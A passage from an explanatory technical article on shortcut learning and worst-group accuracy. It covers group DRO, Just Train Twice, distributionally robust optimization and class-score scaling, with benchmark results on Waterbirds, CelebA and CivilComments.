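Using the core feature alone requires v = 2, with a squared norm of 4. The solution is v = 4/3 and u = 1/3, with a squared norm of only 1.9. This classifier fits all the training data, but it misclassifies any new minority example whose core reading is below 0.25. The core-only classifier would classify all of these correctly.

Statistical skew comes from the slowness of gradient descent and occurs even when the geometry is harmless. Suppose the core reading and the shortcut are both always +1 or −1, and the core reading always equals the label. The max-margin classifier then ignores the shortcut, whatever the agreement rate. But at the start of training every example has the same loss, so the first step moves the weights towards the average of the data. With 95% agreement, the shortcut weight grows 0.9 times as fast as the core weight. For an exponential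 loss and very small steps, the weights after training time t satisfy

$$v+u=\ln(1+2\rho t),\qquad v-u=\ln\big(1+2(1-\rho)t\big)$$

At ρ = 0.95, the ratio u/v is 0.37 at t = 100, 0.18 at t = 10,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. The early reliance on the shortcut fades only as fast as 1/ln t, because the gradients shrink as the model fits the examples better. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same rate for a wider class of tasks, with slower convergence at higher agreement rates.

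One experiment isolated statistical skew in neural networks by making two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut. This happened with both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

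The two skews also help explain why subsampling can work where upweighting fails. Equal group weights act like an agreement rate of 50%, which makes u zero in the second example, but they don't change the constraints in the first. Subsampling equalizes both the weights and the number of distinct examples, so it should reduce both skews.

### When the shortcut lowers the loss

Reliance on a shortcut can also be a sensible use of limited data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression on inputs with a core part and a correlated shortcut part, each with d coordinates. The label is a linear function of the core part plus noise, so the shortcut doesn't help predict the label once that function is known. They fitted the model by ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared norm of the weights to the squared error. To measure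 reliance on the shortcut, they replaced the core part of an input with an unrelated one and calculated how strongly the model's output still varied with the original label.

With no penalty and more examples than coordinates, the model's reliance on the shortcut is zero on average. As the penalty strength λ increases from zero, in-distribution test loss falls at first, and reliance on the shortcut rises. Reliance is positive and still increasing at the λ with the lowest test loss. The penalty reduces the damage from noisy labels, but it also spreads weight from the core coordinates to the shortcut coordinates correlated with them. Someone who tunes λ for in-distribution loss will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut, even though the shortcut would be worthless with unlimited data.

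The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, uncorrelated core coordinates with equal variance, and enough examples relative to the number of coordinates. It concerns squared error in regression, so it gives no figures for worst-group accuracy. However, Bombari and Mondelli saw the same pattern in linear regression on coloured digits.

They also show that a model with far more random projections than training examples behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when λ is zero. That hidden penalty is

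$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

where n is the number of training examples and the second fraction measures how nonlinear the model's activation function is. Very wide models of this type can therefore rely on a shortcut with no explicit penalty at all, though less so as n grows. In one experiment with a nearly linear activation function, the reliance almost disappeared.

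This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that a strong penalty improves worst-group error, but the training objectives differ. Under ordinary training, a moderate penalty shifts weight to the shortcut. In a large model trained with upweighted minority groups, a strong penalty prevents memorization, so the group weights affect training again.

### Larger pretrained networks

Later experiments found that larger models don't always do worse on the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ConvNeXt-V2 image networks with 3.4 to 88 million parameters and pretrained BERT text networks with 4.4 to 109 million. With a suitable method of class balancing, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points for networks that fitted the training data perfectly and up to 40 points for those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, increasing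 model size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most clearly on CivilComments.

Waterbirds and CelebA accuracy kept improving well past the size at which the ConvNeXt networks reached 100% training accuracy, where the memorization account would predict a decline. LaBonte and colleagues have no firm explanation. Pretraining alone can't be the reason, because the 2020 Waterbirds models also used pretrained features. But those models were enlarged by adding random projections of the same fixed features, which added capacity to memorize but no new information about birds. A larger pretrained network, by contrast, may also have better core features, leaving fewer examples to memorize. The results for ResNets, an older family of image networks, were more mixed. Balancing made the effect of size more favourable on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it raised accuracy at every size without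 changing the effect of size.

### Generative classifiers

Once a classifier has used the shortcut to fit the majority examples, it has little left to learn from them. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried to avoid this with generative classifiers. A generative classifier estimates how probable the input is under each label and uses Bayes' rule to turn these estimates into a prediction, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of the label given the input directly. The generative classifier therefore has to model the whole picture, including the bird, even when the background is enough to predict the label.

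Li and colleagues compared diffusion models for images and autoregressive language models for text with ordinary classifiers. They trained all the models from scratch.

| Dataset | ERM: in-distribution | ERM: worst group | Generative: in-distribution | Generative: worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

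On Waterbirds, the generative classifier is far better on both average and worst-group accuracy, which is good evidence that the images don't make a trade-off between the two unavoidable. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because ERM on a pretrained network reaches about 97% average accuracy. On CivilComments, the generative classifier loses almost 11 points of in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA, an ordinary network with class-balanced sampling did about as well as the generative classifier on the worst group (68.9%) and better in-distribution (94.1%).

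Model size doesn't seem to explain the generative classifiers' gains. The generative image classifier had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest ordinary classifier, but increasing the ordinary classifier from 50 to 152 layers didn't help on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues trained the same architecture at the same size with each objective, and worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with the ordinary objective and 61.4% with the generative one. During ordinary training, the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished, while during generative training it stayed about as large as the gradient from minority examples.

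The advantage depends on the data. In a Gaussian simulation with a very reliable core feature (σ = 0.15), a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression kept using it until it had thousands. When the core feature was noisier (σ = 0.6), the generative classifier was less accurate than logistic regression both in-distribution and on the worst group. Li and colleagues also say that classifying each input takes an impractical amount of computation, especially with diffusion models.

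### Vision-language and language models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) is the broadest study of model size. It evaluates 194 public vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, from 16 families including CLIP and SigLIP. When only size varied, larger models were on average 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but their worst-group accuracy was 4.2% lower on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with more than one shortcut. Because the study used existing models, the cause may not be memorization of a few exceptions in a benchmark's training set. Across all 194 models, size had almost no correlation with bias when several shortcuts were present (0.05), though it was the best predictor of overall performance (0.68).

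Evidence on language models is less direct, because it comes from changes in behaviour rather than accuracy on labelled groups. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same examples. All three picked up accidental patterns in those examples, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) covers models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Stronger spurious correlations in the training data made these models recall fewer facts and decline fewer questions about unknown people, and larger models were no less affected.

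A remedy may still help larger models more, as class balancing did. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models, which score the answers of other models, built on InternVL networks with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models handle both images and text but often rely on only one as a shortcut. The largest was the most accurate overall, yet all three did badly on the hardest out-of-distribution tests. A training method that reduced reliance on the shortcut raised average out-of-distribution accuracy by 6.4 points for the smallest model and 10.4 for the largest.

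*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about images with 124 kinds of misleading correlation. Even the best models often relied on these correlations. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved accuracy on kinds of correlation that the training had not covered, but it lowered the models' overall performance.

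## What training for the worst group costs in average accuracy

Training against a shortcut typically lowers overall performance, as it did in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. The drop is easiest to see for group DRO. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported its average and worst-group accuracy on three datasets, comparing it on each with an ERM network trained under the same conditions.

### Group DRO step by step

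Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss L_g, which is equivalent to minimizing the loss on the worst group mix q:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Finding the worst group exactly would mean going through the whole training set after every step, so the algorithm keeps running weights q instead. At each step it picks a group at random, each with the same probability, and draws one example from it. It then raises that group's weight according to the example's loss, rescales all the weights so that they add up to one, and takes a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight:

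$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell}}{\text{sum of all weights}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla\ell$$

The step sizes η_q and η_θ control how fast the group weights and the network change, respectively. Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η_q is 0.1, and one group has a loss of 2 while the others each have a loss of 0.1. If the losses stay the same, the high-loss group has 69% of the weight after ten draws from each group.

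Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which selected the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, was unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training. For convex losses, they prove that the expected gap between its worst-group loss and the lowest achievable worst-group loss is at most proportional to 1/√T after T steps. The bound is also roughly proportional to the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups requires about four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

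Once the network fits every training example, group DRO has almost no further effect on training. All the losses are close to zero, so the group weights stop changing and the gradients vanish whatever those weights are. With default settings, group DRO and ERM both reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst training group, but both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on the CelebA test set.

Waterbirds is an exception. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy there was 76.9% and ERM's was 60.0%, a difference well beyond sampling error, though Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. The weights may have mattered early in training, before the losses vanished. However, Seo and Han's ERM network reached 76.3%, so other details of training could also explain the difference.

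Group DRO works much better when the network is kept from fitting the training data perfectly. This can be done with a strong penalty on large weights (10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA) or by stopping training early, after a single pass through the data for the image networks. A network that cannot fit every training example loses accuracy on some of them. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM lost it on the worst group, where its training accuracy was only 40.4%, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the difference between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images.

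### The price in 2019

Each pair in the table gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. The last column shows the average accuracy lost divided by the worst-group accuracy gained.

| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Average points lost per worst-group point gained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default | Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | none lost |
| Default | CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | nothing gained |
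| Default | MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | no clear gain |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 | none lost |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 | 0.05 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 | 0.01 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 0.04 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 | 0.12 |

On CelebA, average accuracy fell by about a twentieth of a point for each point gained in worst-group accuracy. It fell more than twice as much per point on MultiNLI, where a stronger penalty did not help and only early stopping produced a clear gain. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, group DRO was better on both measures.

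That last result is largely due to a weak baseline. The strong penalty had lowered ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.3% to 95.7%, and its worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Compared with the default ERM network, group DRO with the strong penalty lost 0.7 points of average accuracy and gained 24.6 points of worst-group accuracy. This is still a small loss, at 0.03 points of average accuracy per point gained on the worst group.

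The choice of baseline matters more for a refined version of group DRO. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group and by only 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by tuning. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land, so training continues to favour the small group after its training loss has fallen. The adjusted network scored 93.7% on average and 90.5% on the worst group. Its price depends on the network it replaces:

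| Waterbirds network replaced | Its accuracies | Average lost | Worst group gained | Lost per point gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM, strong penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 0.03 |
| ERM, default | 97.3 / 60.0 | 3.6 | 30.5 | 0.12 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, no adjustment | 96.6 / 84.6 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 0.49 |

The second row applies to anyone who would otherwise use the most accurate ERM network. The third applies to anyone who already has a group DRO network and is considering the adjustment, which lowers average accuracy by about half a point for each further point of worst-group accuracy. The loss per point also rises in the Gaussian example, though the networks in the table are separate and were tested on one small dataset.

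Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately, choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. One of the methods was upweighting, which here meant sampling every group equally often.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
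| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Compared with tuned ERM, group DRO lost 0.13 points of average accuracy for each point of worst-group accuracy it gained on Waterbirds, 0.05 on CelebA and 0.12 on MultiNLI. Upweighting lost less per point gained on Waterbirds, 0.08, but it gained fewer points. On MultiNLI it lowered both accuracies. Upweighting sets weights only by group size, so it can overemphasize a group that is rare but easy, whereas group DRO lowers a group's relative weight when its loss falls below the others.

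### Where the lost accuracy goes

A group DRO network loses accuracy mostly on the large groups. The objective counts only the highest group loss, so the 73% of Waterbirds training images that show landbirds on land get no more weight as a group than the 1.2% that show waterbirds on land.

In the published CelebA results, group DRO with the strong penalty raised accuracy on blond men, ERM's worst group, by at least 48.9 points. Blond men make up 0.9% of the test set, so this added about 0.4 points to the average. But the average fell by 2.3 points, so the other three groups together must have lowered it by at least 2.7 points.

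Blond women can account for only part of the drop. They make up 12.4% of the test set, and accuracy on them was still at least 86.7%, so they cannot have lowered the average by more than 1.7 points. At least one point must therefore have come from people who are not blond. The true figure is probably higher, because a network that more readily predicts "blond" should do better on blond women. If accuracy on blond women stayed the same, accuracy on everyone who is not blond fell by about 3.2 points.

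The size adjustment on Waterbirds lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. The two minority groups make up only 5% of the weight, and accuracy on both was still at least 90.5%, so the majority groups must account for at least 2.6 points of the drop. When Sagawa and colleagues raised C from 2 to 4, accuracy rose further on waterbirds on land but fell on landbirds on land. Once accuracy is about equal across groups, putting more weight on the small groups lowers both worst-group and average accuracy.

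### Methods that need fewer group labels

Group DRO needs to know the group of every training example, and somebody usually has to label the shortcut attribute by hand. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) sorts existing methods by this requirement. Group DRO uses group labels in both the training and validation data. Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining need them only in the validation data, which is usually much smaller.

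Training for the worst group can help even when the group labels are imprecise. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

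Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network, then trains a second network with more weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. If the first network follows the shortcut, its mistakes are mostly minority examples, so they can stand in for group labels. The method uses group labels from the validation set only to choose settings, such as how long to train the first network.

Just Train Twice depends on the shortcut being easy to learn. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) built two versions of SpuCoSun, an image dataset with four classes and 16 groups. Networks learn the shortcut early in training in one version and later in the other. Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.5% with the early shortcut and 55.8% with the late one. The method also assumes that an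 ERM network's worst-group accuracy rises during training, and results from LaBonte and colleagues suggest that this may hold only with a suitable form of class balancing.

Last-layer retraining usually takes its group-balanced data from the validation set. Training therefore uses group labels directly, but only a few hundred or a few thousand examples need them.

Balancing by class alone needs no group labels. On Waterbirds it leaves the shortcut as strong as before, because about 95% of each class has the matching background regardless of class size. On CelebA it raises blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% of the training data. Gender still predicts hair colour in the balanced data, where 89% of men are not blond and 65% of women are blond. But balancing removes the part of blond men's disadvantage that came from belonging to a rare class.

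Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, tested two kinds of class balancing without group labels and selected models by average validation accuracy. Neither improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy of 67.8% on Waterbirds, but both improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare. The table combines these CivilComments results with those of Joshi and colleagues on the version of SpuCoSun with the late shortcut.

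| Method | Group labels needed | Dataset | ERM | Method | Lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Just Train Twice | Validation | SpuCoSun | 96.0 / 29.3 | 88.8 / 55.8 | 0.27 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | SpuCoSun | 96.0 / 29.3 | 79.9 / 67.3 | 0.42 |
| Group balancing | Training and validation | SpuCoSun | 96.0 / 29.3 | 79.1 / 69.9 | 0.42 |
| Class balancing by loss weights | None | CivilComments | 87.6 / 48.2 | 87.0 / 58.7 | 0.05 |
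| Class balancing by resampling | None | CivilComments | 87.6 / 48.2 | 83.2 / 68.9 | 0.21 |

Just Train Twice loses the least average accuracy of the three SpuCoSun methods, partly because it reaches a lower worst-group accuracy. Shen and Zhao also tried it on Waterbirds without any group labels, choosing the model by its average accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy was then 66.4%, slightly below ERM's, so much of the method's benefit may come from the group labels in the validation set.

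Zheng and colleagues try to do without group labels. A pretrained vision-language model describes each training image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives as possible shortcuts. For each class and extracted word, they compare the classifier's accuracy on images with and without the attribute the word describes. A large difference suggests that the classifier relies on that attribute. They then cluster images with similar patterns of reliance, divide each class by cluster, and train on samples balanced across the resulting groups. They report better performance than earlier methods on five datasets.

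### The radius as a control

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also dispense with groups, and their method has an explicit setting for how much protection to seek. It minimizes the highest loss that any limited reweighting of the training examples can produce:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_w\ \frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1{2n}\sum_i(w_i-1)^2\le\delta$$

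The weights w_i must be nonnegative and average one. The limit δ is the radius. (Duchi and Namkoong call it ρ and study a family of distance measures that includes this one.) With a radius of zero, every weight is one and the method is ERM. As the radius grows, more weight can move to the examples with the highest losses.

The radius sets how far the test mix can move from the training mix while the guarantee still holds. Putting all the weight on a group with share p of the data means giving each member a weight of 1/p, which requires a radius of (1/p − 1)/2. That is 4.5 for a group with a tenth of the data and 42 for waterbirds on land. Changing the agreement rate on Waterbirds from 95% to 50% requires a radius of only 2.1.

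Duchi and Namkoong study a related objective, the average loss on the worst fraction α of the data. When α = 1, this is the ordinary average loss. As α approaches zero, the solution approaches the one that is best for the worst group, even though the method doesn't use group labels. They prove this for mean estimation and linear regression.

Suppose the task is to estimate a single number, and the readings are centred on 0 for 95% of the population and on 1 for the rest. An estimate of 0.05 gives the lowest average squared error, and an estimate of 0.5 gives the lowest squared error for the worst group. If we ignore the noise in the readings, moving from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the minority's squared error from 0.90 to 0.25 and raises the average from 0.05 to 0.25.

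Duchi and Namkoong replaced up to 10% of a set of handwritten digits with typewritten ones and trained a linear classifier on features from a neural network. When 1% of the digits were typewritten, robust training with a radius of 50 lowered error on typewritten digits from 6.0% to 5.2%, and error on typewritten nines, one of the harder classes, from 10.7% to 5.8%. At 10%, error on typewritten digits fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. Error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 points, so average error at the 10% mix hardly changed.

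In another, they classified photographs of dogs into 120 breeds, counting an answer as correct if the right breed was among the classifier's top five. The robust method raised accuracy on the hardest breed from about 3% to 17%, and overall accuracy from about 28% to 38%. They suspect that the robust objective acted as a regularizer here, so the result is weak evidence about the tradeoff. The tradeoff is clearer in their simulations. In a regression problem with a 10% minority, ERM had the lowest average loss and the highest minority loss, and the robust solutions lay between ERM and an estimator that knew the groups.

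Without group labels, a radius large enough to cover waterbirds on land also covers any other set of 56 training images, including the 56 with the highest losses, some of which may be mislabeled. Sagawa and colleagues chose predefined groups partly to avoid preparing for such implausible test sets. Stronger protection can also require more data. Halving the statistical error takes about four times as many examples with the distance measure above, but about eight times as many with one of the more cautious measures in the family. Changing the radius also requires retraining the model, whereas adjusting a trained model's scores does not.

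### More groups and more classes

Average accuracy fell several times as much per point of worst-group accuracy gained on SpuCoSun as on Waterbirds and CelebA. Equal sampling of groups gives the closest comparison, since Sagawa and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both tested it and chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy. With equal sampling, average accuracy fell by 0.08 points per worst-group point gained on Waterbirds, 0.06 on CelebA and 0.42 on SpuCoSun.

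Joshi and colleagues trained over 5,000 models on five image datasets. They found that existing methods left a wider gap between average and worst-group accuracy when there were more groups. With the same number of groups but more classes, the methods also had more trouble keeping average accuracy high while improving worst-group accuracy. For example, UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but UrbanCars has two classes and SpuCoAnimals has four. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

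More groups make the task harder for at least two reasons. If the dataset stays the same size, each group has fewer examples. Worst-group accuracy is also the minimum over more groups, so one difficult group is enough to lower it.

Some of the loss in average accuracy on SpuCoSun seems avoidable. One method in the comparison uses the labelled validation data to train a network to predict the group of each training example. It reached 68.7% accuracy on the worst group and 83.9% on average, while group balancing with the true group labels reached 69.9% and 79.1%. The first method was only 1.2 points lower on the worst group, and its average was 4.8 points higher.

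### Methods that claim to avoid the cost

Shen and Zhao claim that their method never falls below ERM's average accuracy. They attribute the usual loss to a mismatch between the training objective and the test data. A method that weights all groups equally prepares the model for an equal mix, so its average suffers on any other mix. Their remedy is to weight each training example by how much more common it is in the test distribution than in the training distribution:

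$$g(x,y)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

To estimate these weights, they assume the shortcut attribute is evenly spread within each class of the test data. On Waterbirds, with background labels available, their method reached 94.0% average accuracy and 83.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.3% and 67.8% for ERM. But an ERM average of 88.3% is far below the usual 97%, which suggests they averaged over the raw test images, half of which have a misleading background. Beating ERM is much easier on that mix than on the training mix. If the test and training distributions were the same, every weight would be one and the method would reduce to ERM.

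CivilComments is a better test because its training and test mixes are nearly the same. With identity labels, the method averaged 87.9% and ERM 87.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. The method's worst-group accuracy was 43.3%, below ERM's 48.2%. A version that needs no identity labels averaged 87.6% and reached 53.9% on the worst group. Weighting the loss to balance the classes, also without identity labels, raised worst-group accuracy by almost twice as much and lowered average accuracy by about half a point.

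*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) reports state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy without shortcut labels, even when the training data contain no minority examples, and no loss of performance when the data contain no shortcut. The method compresses each image into a list of numbers, each meant to capture one independent property of the image, and measures how strongly each number correlates with the label. During training, it adds noise to each number in proportion to that correlation. The classifier has to give the right answer and keep its output stable despite the noise, so it learns to depend less on the noisiest numbers.

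The method assumes that shortcut features correlate more strongly with the label than core features do. In the Gaussian example with 95% agreement, the shortcut's correlation with the label is 0.90 and the core feature's is 0.71, so the noise would mostly affect the shortcut, as intended. If σ were below about 0.48, the core feature would correlate more strongly with the label and receive more of the noise.

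Even if training for the worst group does not lower average accuracy on data without a shortcut, it could still do so on data with one, where average and worst-group accuracy conflict.

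## Measuring the tradeoff as a curve

Comparing two trained networks shows how much lower average accuracy is in the one with better worst-group accuracy, but the other network might have reached the same accuracies with a different decision threshold. On CelebA, Seo and Han's ERM network had an average accuracy of 95.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 34.5%. Another network, which they trained with more weight on the rarer class, had 94.2% and 70.6%. When they varied the ERM network's decision threshold after training, its accuracies traced a curve that passed through the second network's result, so the extra weight had in effect only moved the threshold rather than taught the second network something new.

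### Domination and the Pareto frontier

One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both average and worst-group accuracy and better on at least one of them. The Pareto frontier consists of the classifiers that no other available classifier dominates. Three of Seo and Han's Waterbirds networks make a small example:

| Waterbirds network | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
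|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 97.2% | 76.3% |
| Group DRO | 95.8% | 88.0% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 87.3% | 86.5% |

Group DRO dominates subsampling. Its worst-group accuracy is only 1.5 points higher, but its average accuracy is 8.5 points higher, mainly because subsampling discards 95% of the training images. Comparing worst-group accuracy alone would miss this larger gap. ERM has higher average accuracy than group DRO but lower worst-group accuracy, so neither dominates the other and both are on the frontier.

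A classifier can dominate another on one mix of groups and still have lower average accuracy on a different mix, unless it is at least as accurate in every group.

### Scaling the class scores

A classifier gives each image x a score ŷ_c(x) for each class c and predicts the class with the highest score. Class-specific scaling multiplies each score by a factor s_c first:

$$\text{prediction}=\arg\max_c\ s_c\,\hat y_c(x)$$

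Suppose a network gives a photograph of a blond man a score of 0.2 for "blond" and 0.8 for "not blond", so it predicts "not blond" when both scores are weighted equally. Multiplying the "blond" score by 5 raises it to 1.0 and changes the prediction to "blond". With two classes whose original scores add up to one, multiplying the "blond" score by s moves the threshold for predicting "blond" from 1/2 to 1/(1 + s), which is 1/6 here.

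Seo and Han varied the factors from about 1/17,000 to 17,000 and plotted average accuracy against worst-group accuracy. To pick a point on the curve, they chose the factors that maximized the chosen accuracy measure on validation data with group labels, then applied them unchanged to the test set. With many classes, they tuned the factors one class at a time. The search takes seconds because the network stays the same.

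They summarize each curve by its robust coverage, the area under the Pareto frontier:

$$\text{coverage}=\int_0^1\ \max_s\big\{\mathrm{Worst}(s)\ :\ \mathrm{Average}(s)\ge c\big\}\,dc$$

For each minimum average c, the formula uses the highest worst-group accuracy among the choices of factors whose average accuracy is at least c, or zero if there are none. For example, among the three Waterbirds networks above, group DRO is the best choice for any minimum up to 95.8%, with 88.0% on the worst group. Between 95.8% and 97.2%, only ERM qualifies, with 76.3%. The area is 0.958 × 0.880 + 0.014 × 0.763 = 0.854, or 85.4 on a scale of 100.

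Nearly all of this area lies below an average of 95.8%, where the minimum makes no difference. Coverage therefore depends mostly on the best worst-group accuracy a method can reach. Two curves that differ only at high averages will have similar coverages, so someone who needs an average of at least 95% would do better to read that point off the curve.

The next table gives results for CelebA with a ResNet-18 network, averaged over three runs.

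| Training on CelebA | Unscaled: average / worst | Scaled: highest average | Scaled: highest worst group | Worst-group coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 95.5 / 34.5 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| Class weights | 94.2 / 70.6 | 95.4 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 89.8 / 75.1 | 90.3 | 82.9 | 77.3 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 91.9 / 87.8 | 93.9 | 88.3 | 83.6 |
| Group DRO | 93.2 / 88.4 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 87.3 |

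Scaling raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8% without retraining. It helped group DRO much less, because group DRO was already close to its best worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice beat ERM by 40 points on the worst group before scaling, but afterwards the two were level on that measure and ERM had the higher average accuracy.

The two scaled accuracies in each row come from different factors, so no single classifier has both. With the factors chosen for average accuracy, the ERM network scores 95.8% on average and 45.0% on the worst group. Choosing the factors for worst-group accuracy instead gives 92.2% on average and about 82% on the worst group. Unscaled group DRO is better than this second result on both measures, with 93.2% on average and 88.4% on the worst group. Combining ERM's 95.8% average accuracy with its 82.8% worst-group accuracy would wrongly suggest that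 scaling had removed most of the tradeoff.

The coverages are also slightly inconsistent with the accuracies beside them. The area under a curve cannot exceed its highest average accuracy times its highest worst-group accuracy. For group DRO that product is 93.9% × 89.7%, or 84.2, but the reported coverage is 87.3. The best test accuracies may be a little higher than those in the table, because the factors came from validation data. The coverages may also come from different data, so they are safest to use for ranking the methods. A second set of CelebA coverages gives the same order, with 78.9 for ERM and 84.2 for group DRO. These coverages fell to 75.9 and 81.0 when the factors for every point had to come from the validation set.

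### What a threshold can repair

On CelebA, scaling closed about 90% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, so the ERM network must already have been able to tell most blond men from other men. Its threshold was far too strict for blond men, but it suited average accuracy, which scaling could raise by only 0.3 points.

Much of the problem comes from the rarity of blond hair, which appears in only 15% of the training images. A classifier trained for average accuracy needs strong evidence to predict a rare class, which lowers accuracy on both blond men and blond women. Gender still matters, because accuracy is lower on blond men than on blond women at the same threshold. Gender may also explain why the scaled ERM curve stays below the group DRO curve.

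Waterbirds gives a different picture:

| Classifier | CelebA: worst group | Waterbirds: worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 34.5% | 76.3% |
| ERM with class weights in training | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| ERM with one factor per class | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| ERM with separate factors for each cluster | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO, unscaled | 88.4% | 88.0% |

Class weights did not improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and scaling improved it far less than on CelebA. The background in Waterbirds causes errors in both classes. Lowering the threshold for predicting "waterbird" corrects some errors on waterbirds on land, but it also misclassifies more landbirds on water.

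The Gaussian example makes this exact. Multiplying the score for y = +1 by s adds ln s to the log-odds, so the rule becomes the sign of x + at + b, with b = (σ²/2) ln s. The two minority groups then have accuracies of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-t+b}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-t-b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Any b other than zero raises accuracy on one minority group and lowers it on the other. With σ = 1 and an agreement rate of 95%, no class factor can raise worst-group accuracy above 31.9%, although changing the weight on the shortcut would raise it to 84.1%. The Waterbirds dataset is less symmetrical because it has fewer waterbirds on land than landbirds on water, so scaling can help somewhat.

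### Separate thresholds for separate kinds of image

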